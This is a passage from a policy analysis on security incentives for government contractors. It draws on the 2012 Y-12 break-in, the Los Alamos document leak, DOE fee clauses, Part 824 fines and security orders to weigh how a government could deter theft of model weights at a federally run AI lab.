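On 28 September the NNSA recommended that B&W Y-12 end WSI's contract, and gave B&W Y-12 a one-month extension. Its letter expressed "grave concerns" about both companies (Huotari, 2012, *Federal officials recommend WSI contract termination, extend B&W Y-12 contract*). B&W Y-12 dismissed WSI that evening. It offered all the active guards jobs with the same pay and benefits (ExchangeMonitor, *After Firing WSI, B&W Y-12 to Begin Absorbing Pro Force Work Today*). WSI had about 500 guards at the plant. Its top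 managers there had already lost their posts, so the dismissal removed the company from the site but gave its guards the chance to stay.

Some individuals were also punished. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected that the guard company had fired the officer who detained the protesters while more senior people moved to other jobs or retired. In POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, one of the protesters, an 82-year-old nun, denied that the officer had ever taken his eyes off them. The DOE Office of Inspector General had found that the first officer on the scene did look away. By late September the NNSA said that the officers involved had faced dismissal, demotion or suspension, and that it had reassigned three federal officials.

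The contract's end date helps explain the extension for the site operator. B&W Y-12's contract was due to expire on 30 September. If the NNSA had terminated it in mid-August, the company would have lost about seven weeks of work, and the NNSA would have immediately needed someone else to run a plant full of weapons-grade uranium. The more serious threat was to the company's chances of winning the next contract. In its September letter, the NNSA reminded the companies that "past performance will play an important role in upcoming procurement actions."

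### The competition for the next contract

The NNSA had requested bids for that competition in December 2011, seven months before the break-in, largely to save money by putting Y-12 and Pantex under one operator. Three teams had submitted proposals by March 2012. After the break-in, the NNSA added the guard force to the contract and gave the bidders 30 days to revise their offers.

The old operator's two owners were on competing teams, Babcock & Wilcox in Nuclear Production Partners and Bechtel in Consolidated Nuclear Security. The third team drew on the engineering groups Jacobs and Fluor and had no share in the old operator. Because of the break-in, the NNSA lowered the first two teams' past-performance ratings to "satisfactory". It rated the third team "excellent" for its record in work similar to running the two plants. But the competition gave significantly more weight to management,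 cost savings and key staff than to past performance and corporate experience.

In January 2013 the NNSA chose Bechtel's team. *Security breach given 'due consideration' in Y-12, Pantex award* (Huotari, 2013) reports that officials said they had given the break-in the same consideration as other incidents, and that past performance was important but had not decided the outcome. The Jacobs and Fluor team protested that a breach on Bechtel's watch should have disqualified Bechtel's team. GAO rejected the argument because an agency may judge a bidder on its whole record. The NNSA had examined 24 earlier contracts relevant to running the plants, and members of Bechtel's team had mostly earned good to outstanding ratings on them for protecting dangerous materials.

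GAO did uphold a complaint that the official who made the award had accepted all the savings the bidders promised, including sums that the NNSA's own specialists considered unreasonable. The NNSA evaluated the savings again and chose Bechtel's team a second time. GAO's *Nuclear Production Partners LLC* (2014) upheld the second comparison. In it, the two teams tied to the old operator's owners were both rated "satisfactory", so the break-in gave neither an advantage. Bechtel's team won mainly on its approach to savings, its organisation and its lower fees.

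Oak Ridge Today reported that the protests delayed a handover planned for 1 May 2013. Bechtel's team took over in 2014, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Losing bidders protest NNSA's award of Pantex, Y-12 contract to Fluor-led team*. The old operator therefore ran Y-12 for at least 17 months after the break-in, although its contract had been about to expire at the time.

Bechtel received a lower rating because it part-owned the failed operator, but it still won a larger contract covering two plants. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's terms, it had a new job before the old one ended. Babcock & Wilcox lost its place, but the final evaluation gives little reason to think the break-in was the cause. Only WSI lost a contract because of its security failures, and it had been responsible for the guards, not the broken cameras.

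One condition for renewing the new contract also gave the operator a strong reason to think about savings as well as security. To be eligible for any extension beyond the first five years, it had to achieve at least 80 per cent of the savings it had promised for the first three. Most of the bidders' proposed savings came from cutting jobs. The official who made the second award worried that the Babcock & Wilcox team's savings would be so hard to achieve that managers might lose focus on security. GAO also noted a press report that the NNSA had recently waived similar conditions elsewhere, which would make the threat of losing an extension less credible too.

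An incumbent can lose its contract because of a poor record. Day & Zimmermann lost Pantex in 2000 after continuing problems in assembling and dismantling weapons. The government rated its past performance satisfactory and the winner's outstanding, and GAO's *Day & Zimmermann Pantex Corporation* (2000) found that the evidence supported Day & Zimmermann's rating. Those problems affected the plant's main work, where the government could see the results. An undetected theft of model weights would not show up in the same way, because the laboratory would keep producing research as before.

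### Los Alamos under a new operator

A security breach at Los Alamos came to light months after the laboratory changed operators. The Energy Department had put the laboratory's contract out to competition partly because of earlier computer security failures, and a new company, Los Alamos National Security, LLC, took over on 1 June 2006. On 17 October, local police answered a call at the home of a former employee of a laboratory subcontractor. They found a flash drive holding what appeared to be images of classified documents, along with several hundred printed pages with classified markings.

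The documents came from a project to scan the laboratory's paper archive, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The project began in September 2005 under the old operator and finished in August 2006 under the new one. The scanning took place in a vault-type room where no classified computer in the racks had its USB ports blocked. After a compromise in 1999, the Energy Secretary had ordered the laboratory to make it physically impossible to move classified data onto unclassified devices. Seven years later, many of the laboratory's more than 2,700 classified work environments still had open ports.

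Replacing the operator had not closed the ports. The new operator inherited the room, the subcontractor and a half-finished project, and four and a half months was little time to inspect thousands of workplaces. If the copying had spanned the handover, it would also have been hard to say which operator was to blame. Police discovered the copying during a drug investigation, not through the work of either operator.

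The new operator made large changes. Laboratory officials told GAO that since June 2006 they had destroyed about 1.4 million old classified documents, cut the number of electronic storage items they tracked from 87,000 to 4,472, and closed 28 of 142 vaults and vault-type rooms. Having fewer places to guard should have made a missing item easier to notice. But the October discovery had by then put the laboratory and the Energy Department under pressure, so the improvement cannot be credited to the new contract alone. Three years into the operator's term, GAO's *Information Security* (2009) still called for action to protect the classified network and sustain the improvements.

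Los Alamos National Security kept the contract until Triad took over in 2018. That change was probably not a punishment, since it came twelve years after a breach and such contracts normally run for no more than ten years. The 2006 competition had more to do with security, but security was only one of several reasons for it.

### How much the cases can prove

Neither case has a comparison group. Nobody can know how Y-12 would have fared if the NNSA had kept WSI, or had expelled the site operator in August 2012. Several remedies also came at the same time, so if security improved, any of them could have been responsible. Trimble (2013), in *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, told Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office that the department had repaired equipment, reassigned key security staff and fired the guard company. Meanwhile, the operator had retrained guards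 and added fencing, and the government cut its fee.

The record is also biased towards failure, because a break-in makes the news but nobody notices when an operator fixes a fence for fear of losing its contract. The threat of losing a contract may have prevented breaches at other sites, which no inquiry would count.

The timing at Y-12 is more informative. For the seven months before the break-in, the plant's owners knew that a new contract was at stake, and both were bidding for it. That should have made them unusually careful, yet the camera stayed broken for most of that time, even though managers had known about the backlog all along. Plant officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that they had reclassified the cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in and that repairs had begun. Six weeks after the break-in, the company said it had repaired the cameras and much else.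 The show-cause notice arrived nearly two weeks after the break-in, so it may have sped up the work, but the break-in alone could have prompted the repairs.

The prospect of losing the next contract was not enough to get known faults repaired. A show-cause notice might work better because it can make keeping the contract depend on fixing particular defects by a deadline, but the events at Y-12 do not prove that it does. At an AI lab, the government could issue a show-cause notice over an unapproved copy of the weights or an unmonitored connection without waiting for a theft, but only if it knew that the copy or connection existed.

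Replacing the operator can also help by removing poor managers, even if it deters no one. Representative Michael Turner, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for nuclear weapons, welcomed WSI's dismissal because he considered the violations egregious. But he complained that no one in the federal government had been held accountable for them, and he called for wider changes to a culture of mismanagement. Trimble likewise noted that the Energy Department had a long history of both security breakdowns and remedies for them. If the causes lie in federal budgets or oversight, they will remain under a new operator.

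### Finding another operator for an AI lab

The government's threat to replace an operator is only as credible as its options for a replacement. Even in the nuclear weapons industry, the same companies keep returning. Fluor was on a losing team in 2013, then led the team that won the contract for Y-12 and Pantex in November 2021. The security company SOC was on the winning side both times. An agency can also choose a replacement and still depend on the existing operator. After losing bidders protested the 2021 award, NNSA cancelled it, decided to hold separate competitions for the two plants, and took steps to extend the existing operator's contract in the meantime.

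A frontier AI lab would probably have fewer candidates to replace its operator. Khanna addressed his questions about stolen weights to five companies, each of which has its own models to sell or promote. That would be an obvious conflict of interest for the operator of a federally funded research centre. A university or nonprofit would have less of a conflict but would need to recruit people who had trained frontier models. If the operator thinks the shortage of rivals lowers the chance of termination from 50 to 10 per cent, the illustrative deterrents fall to $2.4 million for a visible intrusion and $300,000 for a covert copy.

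The government could try to make dismissal a harsher penalty by barring a failed operator's owners from the next competition. Such a rule would have excluded both Bechtel and Babcock & Wilcox from the 2013 award, with only one of the three teams still eligible. In a field of two or three AI companies, it might leave a single bidder, which could then demand a higher fee or looser terms. The same managers could also easily evade a ban on one owner by returning under another company's name.

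Past performance is also an unreliable guide to choosing the next operator, because unnoticed thefts don't appear on a company's record. An operator that discovers and reports a theft will look worse than one that missed a theft, so a government that simply favours the bidder with fewer known incidents may choose the company that is worse at detecting them.

Replacing the operator could also drive away staff. Y-12 could offer its guards the same jobs at the same plant, but AI researchers have well-paid alternatives, and some might leave rather than work for a new operator, particularly if they joined because of the old one. If the operator were a subsidiary of an AI company, its senior people might return to the parent. The government would keep the buildings, chips and files, but it might lose much of its ability to train the next model. The operator could raise this risk whenever officials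 mentioned termination.

The people who left would also take with them their knowledge of which training methods worked, even though they would lose access to the weights. Secrecy agreements and clearance rules would still bind them, and most would presumably comply. But each change of operator would increase the number of people outside the lab who know how its models were made.

### The risks of a handover

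Competition for a contract can lead employees to leave and copy files before a winner is chosen. In March 2012, while bidders for Y-12 and Pantex were preparing their proposals, a Babcock & Wilcox employee met representatives of Bechtel's team about a job and then resigned. According to GAO, Babcock & Wilcox examined his computer and alleged that he had copied about 1,500 files to a flash drive after resigning. The NNSA investigated and found that virtually all the files concerned unrelated work, and that the rival team had gained no improper information about the bid.

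The matter came up again during the second evaluation. GAO recounts that one of the key people on Bechtel's team, apparently the same man, had denied in a Virginia trade-secrets case that he still had Babcock & Wilcox property, and had then corrected his testimony. The NNSA withdrew a strength it had credited to the team's staff but still gave the team the contract. Nothing in either ruling suggests that he took classified material. But his former employer learned of the copying only when it checked the computer after he had resigned, and a large enough portable drive could hold a trillion-weight model.

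More people need access after a new contractor is chosen, because the incoming team has to learn how the systems work before the outgoing team leaves. The Y-12 contract allowed four months for this transition. If an AI lab followed RAND's suggestion of no more than 50 people in the room with readable weights, an overlap of two full teams would raise the number to 100. The old team would include people who had just lost their jobs or expected to, and the new team would include people whose colleagues did not yet know them well enough to notice unusual behavior.

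The new operator would have to replace passwords, administrator accounts and the cryptographic keys that mark software as approved. A former employee, or someone who had stolen that employee's password, could still get in through any account it overlooked. The new operator would also have to take over the monitoring system without a gap. An intruder who knew the handover date could plan to copy the weights then, when unusual logins and large transfers could be mistaken for part of the transition.

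Suppose the handover adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a theft, and the new operator then lowers the yearly chance by half a percentage point. It would take four years, most of a five-year contract, for the lower yearly risk to make up for the risk added by the handover.

A handover does offer a chance to discover a theft that the old operator missed or kept quiet about. New administrators have little reason to hide their predecessors' mistakes and a strong reason to record them, since they could otherwise be blamed later. The government could require a full search for unexplained copies, accounts and connections before the new operator accepts responsibility. The search would also produce a dated record to settle disputes like the one that could have arisen at Los Alamos. It would depend on the old operator's logs being intact, so the government would do better to keep its own copies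 throughout the contract.

Replacing only part of the operation would reduce the disruption. WSI was dismissed two months after the break-in, while the site operator stayed for well over a year. An AI lab could put custody of the weights, keys and access records in a separate contract, which the government could reassign without disrupting the researchers. But Y-12 had separate contracts for guards and equipment when the protesters broke in, and the NNSA merged them afterwards because nobody was responsible for security as a whole. If weights went missing from an AI lab with a separate custodian, the custodian and the lab's operator could each blame the other.

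## Fees and fines

The government can take money from an operator every year without having to find a new one, even for failures too small to justify ending a contract. At its own sites, the Energy Department can give the operator a poor yearly rating, cut its fee for a particular security failure, or fine it for breaking a rule.

### The yearly rating

The department's purchasing regulations, in *Solicitation provision and contract clauses*, require contracts to run its sites to include terms on a base fee and a performance fee, which is the at-risk part. For each fiscal year, the NNSA has a plan that lists goals for the operator and attaches a share of the at-risk fee to each. After the year ends on 30 September, site and headquarters officials compare the operator's work with the plan and rate its performance on each goal, using ratings such as "satisfactory" or "very good". These ratings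 help determine how much of the fee the operator receives.

Suppose the total at-risk fee is $50 million and one goal accounts for a tenth of it, or $5 million. If a satisfactory rating earns half of that $5 million and a very good rating earns 85 per cent, moving up from satisfactory to very good is worth $1.75 million to the operator.

B&W Y-12 could have earned $60.9 million in fees in fiscal 2012, the year protesters broke into the uranium plant. *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million* (Huotari, 2013) reported that it received $35.9 million, or 59 per cent. The NNSA attributed $12.2 million of the $25 million shortfall to the break-in, so slightly more than half of the lost fee had other causes.

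The company lost all of its security-related fee, and the NNSA deducted another $10 million for overall management. If these two losses make up the $12.2 million, the security-related fee was about $2.2 million, less than 4 per cent of what the company could have earned that year. Most of the penalty was therefore a deduction that officials decided on after the break-in, and a manager planning the year's work could not have known whether there would be one or how large it would be.

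Even $12.2 million is a weak deterrent. In the earlier example, extra effort lowered the yearly chance of a breach by 0.10, so an operator certain to lose $12.2 million after a breach would give up only about $1.2 million a year for it. The rule requiring a second approval for file transfers cost the operator $9.3 million in research.

The following year's ratings appear in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Babcock & Wilcox Technical Services Y-12, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2013), dated twelve weeks after that year ended.

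| Goal | Share of at-risk fee | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons work | 27% | Very good |
| Other national security work | 8% | Very good |
| Science, technology and engineering | 2% | Excellent |
| Security, infrastructure, environment and institutional management | 53% | Satisfactory |
| Leadership | 10% | Satisfactory |

More than half of the fee depended on a goal whose name began with "security" but which covered nine areas: security, safety, business, information technology, buildings, environment and health, construction projects, quality assurance, and the operator's system for checking its own work. If the nine areas counted equally, security determined about 6 per cent of the at-risk fee. On a $50 million fee, with the payments assumed above, raising the security rating alone from satisfactory to very good would have earned the operator about $1 million more.

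The single rating also doesn't show what the operator did well or badly. The NNSA wrote that the company was still recovering from the break-in and criticised the design of a new uranium processing building, and either could have kept the rating low. The NNSA counted some security work under "leadership" instead, where it praised the company for quickly absorbing more than 500 guards.

An AI lab's contract could avoid this by making the protection of weights a separate goal. If that goal determined 30 per cent of a $50 million fee, the same improvement in rating would be worth $5.25 million. Officials would still have to know which rating the operator deserved.

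### Cutting the fee after a security failure

After the ratings determine how much the operator has earned, the government can take some of it back. Congress requires the Energy Department to reduce an operator's pay when the operator or any of its employees breaks a rule on protecting classified information. *970.0404-2 General*, a provision of the department's purchasing rules, names the contract clause that implements this requirement.

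The clause, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), divides failures into three degrees by the harm they cause or could reasonably cause to national security. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, decides the degree and the size of the cut. The last column below shows the cut in dollars for an operator that has earned $40 million for the year.

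| Degree | Harm to national security | Typical classification | Cut in fee | Cut from $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Exceptionally grave damage | Top Secret, or a special access programme | 26–100% | $10.4–40 million |
| Second | Serious damage | Secret | 11–26% | $4.4–10.4 million |
| Third | Undue risk | Confidential | Up to 11% | Up to $4.4 million |

The clause applies to a failure that creates a risk of losing secrets, even if nobody has stolen any. It also covers failing to report a loss promptly or to fix known weaknesses in time. A camera left broken for six months could cost an operator money even without a break-in, if the fault put classified information at risk.

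Even if it has not discovered a theft, the government can cut the contractor's fee for neglecting a security rule. This makes the fee clause a better guard against covert copying of the weights than the threat of replacing the contractor.

Suppose the operator is tempted to drop the second-approval rule, which would be a first-degree failure. Enforcing the rule costs $9.3 million in research. If the operator expects the smallest first-degree cut, $10.4 million, it will enforce the rule only if it thinks the government has about a 90 per cent chance of noticing. If it expects to lose the whole $40 million, a 23 per cent chance is enough.

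The contracting officer must consider mitigating factors, which can bring a fee reduction below the usual minimum percentage. These factors include how much control the operator had over the event, what it did beforehand to prevent it, and whether it found the problem itself. An operator that lost weights through a flaw in a government-chosen chip could make a good case for leniency because it had little control over the flaw.

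Officials may also hesitate to penalise a company they work with every day. In the department's other contracts, the contracting officer needs a senior official's agreement to cut the fee, and also to leave it uncut after a failure that would otherwise justify a cut. These requirements are in *Conditional Payment of Fee, Profit, and Other Incentives*, a subpart of the same regulations. An AI lab's contract could adopt the requirement for agreement to leave a fee uncut, so that the contracting officer could not quietly waive a penalty.

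Under the clause, the government can apply the cut even if it learns of a failure years later, and the operator must then return any excess payment. But the cuts for any period cannot exceed the fee for that period, so an operator that lost the weights in its first year would still keep what it earned in the next four. The clause describes repayments during the contract and a final settlement at its end, but not how the government would recover money after that.

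For model weights, the bigger difficulty is that the security part of the clause covers only classified information. If the government left the weights unclassified to make them easier for researchers to use, the operator could lose them without triggering a fee cut. If the government classified them, the maximum cut would depend on the level it chose. An operator that earned a $40 million fee could forfeit all of it over Top Secret weights, but normally no more than $10.4 million if the same weights were Secret.

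The clause is also specific to the Energy Department, so another department sponsoring the lab would have to write its own version into the contract.

### Fines for breaking the rules

The Energy Department can also fine a contractor or subcontractor for violating rules on classified information. The regulation governing these fines, Part 824 of Title 10, sets a maximum of $187,668 for each violation (eCFR, *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties*). That figure dates from December 2024. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had left officials without the price data they needed to adjust it, as Vought (2026) explained to federal agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

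The regulation has three severity levels, with starting fines of 100, 50 and 10 per cent of the maximum. In practice the Department of Energy rounds the maximum down to $187,000, according to its *Civil Penalty Tables* (2025), which lists starting fines of $187,000, $93,500 and $18,700.

The same tables show that the size of a fine can have little to do with the seriousness of the offence. The maximum for mishandling certain sensitive but unclassified nuclear information is $337,966, about 80 per cent more than for classified information. Congress set both at $100,000, but it set the first in 1981 and the second in 1999, so the first has been rising with inflation for longer. Congress could use the higher fine as a precedent for authorising fines over model weights without requiring the government to classify them.

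A single fine of $187,000 is small for a company that earns tens of millions of dollars in fees, but each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation. If an operator left an unapproved connection to the weights open for a year, the maximum fine would be about $68 million at the highest severity level and $6.8 million at the lowest. By policy, the department reserves fines on this scale for operators that knew or should have known of a violation and did not report and correct it.

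To impose a fine, the department first sends the contractor a notice describing the violation, and the contractor has 30 days to reply. If the department confirms the fine, the contractor can demand a hearing, where the department must prove that the violation more likely than not occurred. It would be hard to prove that someone had secretly copied the weights and erased the logs, but much easier to prove that the operator had kept the weights on a server where the rules forbade them.

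The rules would need careful drafting, because the department can fine an operator for breaking a rule only if that rule provides for fines. The department has a slower remedy for conduct that no such rule covers. When a contractor's actions put classified information at risk, the Energy Secretary can order it to correct the problem, and the department can fine it for disobeying.

At the nuclear weapons sites, the department's enforcement director recommends fines, but the head of the NNSA issues them. If the two disagree, the director can take the matter to the Deputy Secretary. The NNSA depends on the sites' operators to make and maintain weapons, so its head has a reason to avoid a quarrel with them. A government AI lab would have the same problem if the agency waiting for the next model also decided whether to fine the company training it.

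An operator cannot excuse a violation by saying it lacked the money to comply. If it cannot afford to follow a rule, it must request an exemption. If it doesn't get one, it must work with the department to change, reduce or stop the work that breaks the rule. At an AI lab, that could mean halting a training run until the operator can supervise everyone with access to it. An operator has a better defence if a federal official told it in writing to do what it did.

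### Rewards for owning up

Part 824 gives contractors a strong reason to report their own violations. The department can cut the starting fine by up to 50 per cent if the contractor finds and promptly reports the violation, and by up to another 50 per cent if it corrects the problem quickly and thoroughly, so a contractor that does both may pay nothing.

The discount may still be too small. For example, an operator might find a copy of Top Secret weights on the wrong server. If it reports the copy, it pays no fine but expects to lose $5 million through a lower rating and damage to its reputation. If it deletes the copy and says nothing, it loses money only if the government finds out. If that happens 100 days later, each day of silence could count as a separate violation, so the operator might pay $18.7 million in fines on top of the $5 million loss.

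Hiding the copy costs the operator less on average than reporting it if the chance of detection is below 21 per cent, and the earlier example put that chance at 20 per cent. The government could make reporting the cheaper choice by promising not to lower the yearly rating for a mistake that the operator reported at once, or by keeping a duplicate of the access logs, which would raise the chance of detection.

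### Nonprofit operators and the future of the fines

The U.S. Code's *Civil monetary penalties for violations of Department of Energy regulations* caps the fines on certain nonprofits in any fiscal year at the fees the department paid them that year. A neighbouring section of the Code identifies these nonprofits as contractors, subcontractors and suppliers.

The cap protects a university from having to pay fines out of its teaching budget. It also means a nonprofit that ran a laboratory for no fee could not be fined. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a nonprofit or university operate its proposed AI laboratory, so a government following that advice would have to pay a substantial fee for fines to work. With a $5 million fee, fines at the daily maximum for a serious violation would reach the cap in 27 days, after which the operator could not be fined further that year, even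 if the violation continued.

The fines may not last. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a rule that would have set expiry dates for many of its regulations, under an order from President Trump that agencies regularly justify keeping their energy rules. Part 824 would have ended after one year unless the department extended it. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after objections, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but an identical proposal was still pending, with no date for a decision.

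The withdrawn rule gave five years to two sets of rules on handling classified information, because they help the department protect its people, sites and secrets. It gave only one year to the regulation for fining contractors that break those rules. The department left out its main nuclear safety rules, partly because they support the government's protection of contractors against liability for nuclear accidents, and casting doubt on that protection could make contractors harder to find.

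If Part 824 had expired, the department could still have cut fees, because that power comes from the purchasing regulations and the contract. A government that wanted to use fines to protect model weights for decades would be safer if a law passed by Congress set out both the power to impose them and the procedure for doing so.

### When paying for research weakens security

A security fee competes for the operator's effort with everything else in the contract that earns it money. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains that if an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks and pays for those, the worker shifts effort away from the others. For instance, a teacher who earns a bonus for pupils' test scores may spend less time teaching creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

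Employers might therefore do better with weaker rewards, even for tasks they can measure perfectly. If the government can measure research but not security, and the operator does not mind financial risk, the model gives the best reward for each extra unit of research as

reward = *v* − *d* × *s*

Here *v* is what another unit of research is worth to the government, *s* is what a unit of security is worth, and *d* is how much security the operator gives up to produce another unit of research.

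Suppose a research milestone is worth $10 million to the government, but the operator would skip security checks to reach it on time, and those checks reduce the expected loss from theft by $7 million. The best reward for the milestone is then $3 million. If the skipped checks reduced the expected loss by $12 million, any reward for the milestone would do more harm than good, and the government should pay a flat fee instead.

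The effect of research rewards on security depends on how much the two tasks compete. The rewards are unlikely to reduce the number of guards as long as there is money for both. They are most likely to weaken the measures that take researchers' own time, such as second approvals. These measures also do the most to prevent covert copying.

The Y-12 evaluation for fiscal 2013 shows that a government can measure some parts of an operator's work more precisely than others. The National Nuclear Security Administration reported that the plant had reached 102 per cent of its target on one warhead programme, 105 per cent on dismantlement and 153 per cent on disposal of material. Its summary gave no figures for the recovery from the break-in. The year before, the company was rated "very good" for its programme work while a camera on the fence remained broken.

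This fits the theory but does not prove that production targets caused the neglect. The company also had a backlog of repairs, a separate guard contractor and a shrinking security budget. Testing the theory would require comparing similar sites whose contracts weight production differently.

Under the fee clause, financial incentives for finishing work on time or cutting costs must never interfere with the operator's safety system. The clause has no similar sentence about the security of classified information. Adding one would be easy, but it would do little by itself if the operator could still earn more for finishing a training run than for guarding it well.

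The contrast would be sharper at a frontier AI lab than at Y-12. It would be obvious whether the operator had finished training a model by the promised date and how well the model scored on standard tests, but nobody could be sure whether a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights.

A separate security goal would not remove the problem, because some parts of security are also easier to count than others. An operator can easily show that it has trained all its staff and installed software updates within a week, but it has much less to show for a month spent looking for an intruder who may not exist. The operator would earn more by not looking if part of the fee depended on having few incidents.

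Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving tasks that are easy to measure to one person and tasks that are hard to measure to another. The government can then offer strong rewards for the first job without drawing effort away from the second. This is another argument for a separate custodian of the weights, which would receive a largely flat fee and have no stake in research deadlines. The divided responsibility seen at Y-12 is still an argument against having one.

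### Whether the money is large enough

Even a well-designed fee may be too small to matter to a large AI company. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). The entire fee that B&W Y-12 could have earned in fiscal 2012, $60.9 million, is about 0.15 per cent of that.

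The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. OpenAI has to pay for its staff and computers out of its revenue, whereas the government reimburses most of an operator's costs, which leaves much of the fee as profit. A frontier lab would probably also cost far more to run than Y-12 and earn its operator a larger fee. At 3 per cent of spending, roughly what the winning team proposed for Y-12 and Pantex, the operator of a lab with a budget of $10 billion a year would earn $300 million, which is still less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue.

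The same money could be decisive for a university or a nonprofit. The Software Engineering Institute, which the Federation of American Scientists uses as a model, has a yearly budget of about $130 million, and a $61 million fee would equal nearly half of that. The choice of operator may therefore matter more than the exact percentages in the fee clause.

A small cut might still influence a large company by damaging its reputation. The NNSA has published yearly evaluations, and a bank or hospital deciding whether to trust an AI company with its data might care that the company had failed to protect the government's model. The lost business could far exceed the fee. But the government might keep a theft of weights secret, and the Energy Department's meetings with contractors about possible fines are normally closed to the public. Bechtel's later success at Y-12 also suggests that a company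 can recover from a damaged record.

A company might also run the lab mainly for access to the government's computers. If the contract gave the operator 5 per cent of the time on machines that cost $2 billion a year, that share would be worth $100 million a year, more than the whole Y-12 fee. The government could suspend this access after a security failure without stopping the lab's own work. However, the company's private projects would run on the same machines as the government's weights, which would create another way for the weights to leak.

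Penalties for individual managers would be cheaper. Part 824 does not allow the department to fine a contractor's employees, although the department can treat a violation as more serious if a senior manager took part. The contract could instead require the operator to tie part of its executives' bonuses to security, or to replace them after a serious failure. An executive may care more about losing a $500,000 bonus than the parent company cares about losing $12 million.

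That executive would also be the person best placed to conceal a failure. A contract would give managers less reason to hide problems if it let them keep their bonuses when they reported a problem promptly and took several years' bonuses from anyone who concealed one.

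## Binding security standards

The government can fine an operator or cut its fee for poor security only if the operator has broken a rule. At the Energy Department's sites, a rule passes through several stages before it binds the operator.

### How a fence becomes a duty

Security planning at a nuclear site begins with the design basis threat, the department's official description of the attackers the site must be ready for and their capabilities. An AI lab would need an equivalent, such as the attacker assumed in the draft SL5 standard.

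The department then writes an order. The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) required new fences around restricted areas to be chain link, at least seven feet high and topped with barbed wire or barbed tape. The openings in the mesh could be no larger than two inches, and the fence had to reach within two inches of firm ground.

A contracting officer makes the order binding on an operator by adding the order's contractor section to the contract, through the clause that lists the directives the operator must follow. For the 2021 order, the operator could first estimate the effect on its costs, schedule and technical work, and suggest how to tailor the requirements. Sites had one year from the order's issue date to comply. A site that needed more time had to submit a schedule and describe the weaknesses that the delay would leave.

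The operator describes its barriers in a site security plan, which a federal security official at the site approves. An operator could use a decorative fence instead of chain link if tests showed that it delayed intruders at least as well. For most other departures from the order, the operator needed a formal risk assessment, and headquarters security staff had 45 business days to comment.

An operator must keep following a cancelled order until the contracting officer changes the contract. The department replaced the fence order on 5 August 2026. At Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, the old order stayed in the contract until 18 August, according to Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*.

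### How a computer system gets permission to run

The Department of Energy (2024) set its current rules for computer networks in an April 2024 order. Among other things, the order requires a designated official to authorise each system to operate. At an AI lab, the machines that store and train the model would need this authorisation.

The cyber order requires assessments and plans but sets no standard as specific as the seven-foot fence. Its contractor section applies to every contract for running a departmental site. The department's information and intelligence offices jointly manage an assessment of cyber threats, and officials must consider both inside and outside attackers. The part of the department responsible for the laboratory must have a cybersecurity plan and review it every year. Each system needs its own security plan and a list of known weaknesses, with steps for fixing them.

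The authorising official can attach conditions to the permission. For example, the official could let an AI lab start using a new computing cluster on condition that it installs a hardware limit on outgoing data within 90 days. The official can also extend an old authorisation by up to a year for certain reasons, including that the government is putting the system's contract out to competition. A cluster holding model weights could therefore go longest without a fresh review just as one operator is handing over to another.

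Much of the cyber order depends on judgement. Officials may tailor protections to reduce risk to an acceptable level at a reasonable cost, and the authorising official can exempt a system from a requirement. Berkeley Lab's *Summary of Order* explains that, under the previous version, the laboratory managed its risks within limits it set jointly with the federal site manager. Competent inspectors may disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, which makes compliance harder to verify than with a physical requirement such as a fence.

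Laboratories may also be following different versions of the same order. Fermilab's contract has included the 2024 cyber order since its award. Berkeley Lab's *Crosswalk of IT and Cyber Directives and Contract Clauses* still lists the previous version as active, though the laboratory says the crosswalk is not the official record.

### What the department changed in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) issued a separate security order for its nuclear energy facilities. The order requires a security plan for each site and lets only federal officials decide to accept a security risk. It was probably part of the wider rewrite of experimental reactor rules that National Public Radio revealed in January 2026. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, Lyman (2026) objected on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists that the department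 had secretly cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements. He called the new standards vague and difficult to enforce.

The Department of Energy extended a similar approach to its other sites with *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which replaced eight orders, including the one on fences. Its stated purpose is to move from "one-size-fits-all" methods to measures suited to each site's risks. It omits the earlier fence specifications, and each operator now analyses its own site, chooses its barriers and describes them in its security plan. An employee of the operator may direct this work, but a federal official must still approve the plan.

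Nuclear weapons sites still start from the design basis threat. Other sites now work from site-specific threat findings that a federal official approves.

An approved security plan has the same force as a departmental order, so the department can fine an operator for breaking the parts that protect classified information. Because the operator drafts the plan, it has a reason to keep the wording loose. If it promises to check the access logs every day, each missed day is a violation, whereas the department may never be able to prove a violation of a promise to check them "regularly". Enforcement therefore depends heavily on whether the federal official approving the plan insists on specific wording.

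The 2026 order covered one part of a larger overhaul. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) reports that the overhaul, formerly called Project Velocity, aims to give scientists and engineers more time for their main work while maintaining safety. Its first phase revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in Berkeley Lab's contract, according to the lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). The lab says that modernising the rules does not mean weakening them.

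The Department of Energy has relaxed some requirements but tightened others. In February 2026, it replaced a 1992 intelligence order with one that covers insider threats and adds mandatory counterintelligence requirements to contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026).

It is too early to tell whether the August order has made any site less secure. The order requires contractors to regularly assess and report their own performance. At Y-12, a policy of relying on the contractor's own controls had discouraged federal officials from stepping in, so officials will need to be clear that they can still intervene.

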